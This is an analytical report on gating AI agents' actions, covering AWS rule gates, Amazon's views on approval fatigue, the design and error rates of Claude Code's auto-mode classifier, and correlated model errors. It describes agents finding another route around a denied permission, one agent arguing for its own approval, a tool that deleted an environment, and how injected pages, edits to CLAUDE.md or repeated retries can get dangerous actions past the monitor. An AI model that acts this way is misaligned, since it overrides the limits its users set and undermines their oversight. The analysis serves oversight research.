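AWS wants fixed rules to decide which actions wait for a person. A hostile web page that has misled the agent might also persuade a language model to rate the agent's action as low-risk, so AWS makes the model's rating optional and requires the rules to recheck it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, propose a similar gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. This default is cautious, but the person's workload depends on how many safe actions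 the rules classify as low-risk. Huang and Zhou did not test this design.

Fixed rules have two weaknesses. First, people disagree about which actions are risky, so whoever writes the rules has to settle those disagreements. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports an agreement score of 0.52 among reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Second, a rule can miss a harmful action written in a form the rule doesn't match. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for commands beginning "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, does not match the same command with an option placed before "push".

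### Amazon's argument against approval prompts

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that human approval is not necessarily the "gold standard". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* describes his comparison with an emergency room, where a new nurse responds to every alarm, but discipline erodes after weeks of false alarms and staff eventually miss a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who approve AI agents' actions to follow the same pattern, starting well but "pretty quickly" doing a poor job.

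He also argues that refusing an agent permission may not stop it. An agent asked to upgrade a database may try to delete and recreate it, and if it lacks permission to delete, it looks for another way to do it. Amazon has had better results from telling the agent why it can't do something, for example because customers would lose service.

Brandwine would instead limit what each agent can do and keep a person accountable for it throughout. Amazon gives every agent its own identity, so a log shows which agent acted and for which employee. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and software narrows those permissions to suit the task. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA* explains that Amazon has found that human oversight works badly at high speed but is not abolishing it.

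His account fits the experiments on permission prompts, although he offers an analogy and his own experience rather than error rates. But it is an argument only against frequent requests, and a hospital with too many false alarms would do better to fix the alarms than to stop sending nurses. Accountability also can't restore a deleted database. Permission limits can prevent the deletion, but some agents need to delete things for their work. For those agents, someone has to decide either when granting the permission or when the agent tries to use it, and that person can see which database is involved only at the later point.

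Human oversight can also involve more than approving an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines the riskiest tasks. Other systems let people correct a proposed action or redirect the agent partway through a task.

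Amazon still relies on human approval for some work. AWS's guidance calls for people to approve payments and deletions, and Amazon's shopping division reportedly added senior sign-off for AI-assisted code in March. Futurism's *Amazon Admits Extensive AI Use Is Wreaking Havoc on Its Core Business* describes an earlier incident in which engineers let an AI coding tool make changes, and it deleted and recreated an entire software environment. Amazon blamed its user access setup, which supports Brandwine's preference for tighter permissions. An approval prompt showing that the tool was about to delete the environment might also have prevented the incident.

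### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode hands most of these decisions to software. It has become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the product's documentation describe the process:

1. The software applies the user's own rules, which can forbid an action or require a prompt for it.
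2. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run immediately. So do narrow commands that the user has already allowed, but auto mode suspends broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program.
3. Edits to files inside the project folder run immediately, because the user can review them later and restore an earlier version.
4. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most other commands, web requests and changes outside the project.
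5. The classifier gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it considers the same information again and reasons step by step.
6. If the second look confirms the block, the software gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way without trying to get around the block.
7. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

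The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. An agent therefore can't use explanations to get an action approved, as the Mythos 5 agent tried to do with the software maintainer. Hiding the results also meets part of AWS's objection, because the classifier never reads the web page that may have misled the agent. The classifier does read CLAUDE.md, an instruction file often kept in the project, so an attacker who can edit that file may still influence the classifier.

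Hiding the results prevents the classifier from checking the agent's work against them. If an agent built this way handled the $48,200 invoice, the classifier would receive the instruction to pay and a tool call containing an account number, but not the invoice. It could stop a payment that nobody requested, but it couldn't detect a misread digit. Claude Code's classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do, whereas a bank's checker is also supposed to check that the details are right.

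An instruction counts as authorisation only if it is specific enough. "Clean up the repo" does not permit the agent to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but "force-push this branch" does. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, stay blocked even if the user asks for them.

### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary work by its own staff, on real cases of overreach from its incident records, and on invented attempts to leak data.

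| Test | Measure | First look only | Both looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most of the false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions that the first look would have blocked. The 17 per cent is imprecise because there were only 52 cases. If the classifier missed 9, the plausible range is about 9 to 30 per cent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

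In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a pull request as permission to force-push. The user could easily say whether they had meant that, but they aren't consulted because the classifier has already treated the action as authorised. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an independent evaluation designed around this weakness, with tasks that deliberately leave the user's authorisation ambiguous.

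Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The company still advises human review for high-stakes changes.

Among flagged sessions, Anthropic found a rate of severe harm of 2.4 per cent in auto mode and 6.3 per cent with manual approval. This difference can't establish that auto mode is safer. That would take a trial that randomly assigned users to a mode and counted the harm in all their sessions, not only the flagged ones.

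The flagging alone could produce the gap. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 60 of them seriously harmful, and the safety system flagged all 60. If it flagged 950 manual sessions and 2,500 auto sessions in total, 6.3 per cent of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4 per cent of the flagged auto sessions would be seriously harmful, although the modes were equally safe. This could happen if the system flags attempts that the classifier then blocks. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, since people may give it longer and riskier tasks.

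Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks that used hidden instructions, ten times each, and none succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only about once in 1,100 attempts against the same models without auto mode, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that a project's instructions tell it to use, and he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

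### What would reach the person

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a person reviews every action the classifier would block. With a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, the classifier flags about 40 of the 9,990 safe actions. With a miss rate of 17 per cent, it flags about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. The person reviews about 48 actions, and about one in six is dangerous.

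| Arrangement | Requests the person sees | Dangerous share of requests | Dangerous actions that run unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| First look only | 858 | 1 in 92 | 0.7 |
| Both looks | 48 | 1 in 6 | 1.7 |

The second look spares the person about 810 requests at the cost of one more dangerous action that runs unseen. The general formula for the share of requests that are dangerous is:

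Dangerous share = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

Here π is the share of all actions that are dangerous, m is the classifier's miss rate and f is its false alarm rate. The result depends heavily on π. If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, the person would see about 41 requests, and about one in 49 of them would be dangerous.

The example's figure of 10 dangerous actions is invented, and its error rates come from Anthropic's own staff and may not hold elsewhere. If the classifier missed half of the dangerous actions, the person would see five of them among 45 requests, and the other five would run without review. The example assumes that nobody is trying to overwhelm the person with requests, although the Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind research that anticipates such attacks.

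Reviewing all 10,000 requests would take 22 hours at the 8 seconds per decision that Yan's participants averaged. With the filter, a person could spend two minutes on each of the 48 and finish in about an hour and a half.

The time saved matters only if the person uses it to look more carefully. An action runs if the classifier allows it or if the person approves it after a flag, which is the "either" rule from Sah and Stiglitz's model. If the person approved flagged dangerous actions as often as Anthropic's testers approved planted ones, 7.2 of the 8.3 flagged actions would run. With the 1.7 that the classifier missed, 8.9 out of 10 would run, compared with 8.6 if the same person answered every prompt. For the filter to reduce that number, the person must refuse at least 1.2 times as large a share of the dangerous actions they see as they would without it. People tend to miss fewer targets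 when targets are common, but Yan's participants did not block more overreach when the prompts were filtered.

Blocking flagged actions without asking anyone would let only 1.7 of the 10 run, but it would also stop 40 sound ones. Claude Code's design is closer to this. The agent is told that its action was blocked and usually finds another way, so a false alarm does little harm. But each new attempt gives the classifier another chance to miss a dangerous action. If it had an independent 17 per cent chance of missing each attempt, a persistent agent would get a dangerous action through 31 per cent of the time within two attempts and 43 per cent within three. The limit of three blocks in a row reduces this risk but does not remove it.

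### Would a second model catch the misses?

A company could try to catch more dangerous actions by adding another model, which works best if the models make different mistakes. But *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6, another of Anthropic's Claude models, so it may share some of the agent's blind spots.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they often chose the same wrong answer. Two related models from Meta did so 97 per cent of the time on one set of questions. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so better models may not be more independent checkers.

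Having several models vote doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question wrongly, an average of 87 per cent of them picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which model is right.

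Asking a person only when the software is unsure also works less well when models make the same errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, so neither low confidence nor disagreement would have prompted a request for help. This part of the study covered only 46 questions, and the overlap in wrong answers was not statistically significant.

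A model can still find its own mistakes when its task changes from writing to reviewing. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to review 89 programs they had written, each with a security flaw confirmed by an automated proof tool, and the models identified 70 as flawed. Because every program was flawed, the result does not show how often the models would wrongly flag sound code.

The reviewer's evidence matters too. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model reviewing code without a separate statement of what the code should do can only check the code against itself. In auto mode, the user's messages provide some outside evidence. Using another company's model as the reviewer may help, but *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) acknowledges that comparing such reviewers doesn't separate the effect of their independence from the effect of their ability.

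These studies all cover exam questions and code. They did not measure how often an agent and its classifier would both misjudge the same dangerous action.

### Breast scans that get one reader or two

A large randomised trial in breast screening, MASAI, tested letting software decide how much human attention each case receives. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

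About 90 per cent of the scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that this cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent and increased cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's latest results, published in January 2026. They also cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one, and which include some that screening missed. Among the 105,934 women randomised, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading (HealthDay, 2026). The AI-supported method met the trial's test for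 being no worse than standard reading, but the 12 per cent reduction could be due to chance.

Screening with AI support also detected a larger share of all cancers. Standard reading found 73.8 per cent of them, according to Epocrates, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a statistically significant increase of 6.7 per cent with AI support. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

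MASAI supports routing by risk, but not letting software clear cases alone, because at least one radiologist read every scan. In a separate group of women, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening found, but to only 45 per cent of the interval cancers. In MASAI, a cancer with a lower score would still have had one human reader, whereas a dangerous action that auto mode's classifier misses still runs. The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from the routing rather than the marks on the scans.

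A company that uses a classifier to approve actions has no natural equivalent of an interval cancer, since some harmful actions never come to light. It could have people examine a random sample of the actions the classifier allowed. In the worked example, the classifier allows 9,952 actions, of which only 1.7 are dangerous, so reviewers would have to examine nearly 6,000 to expect to find one.
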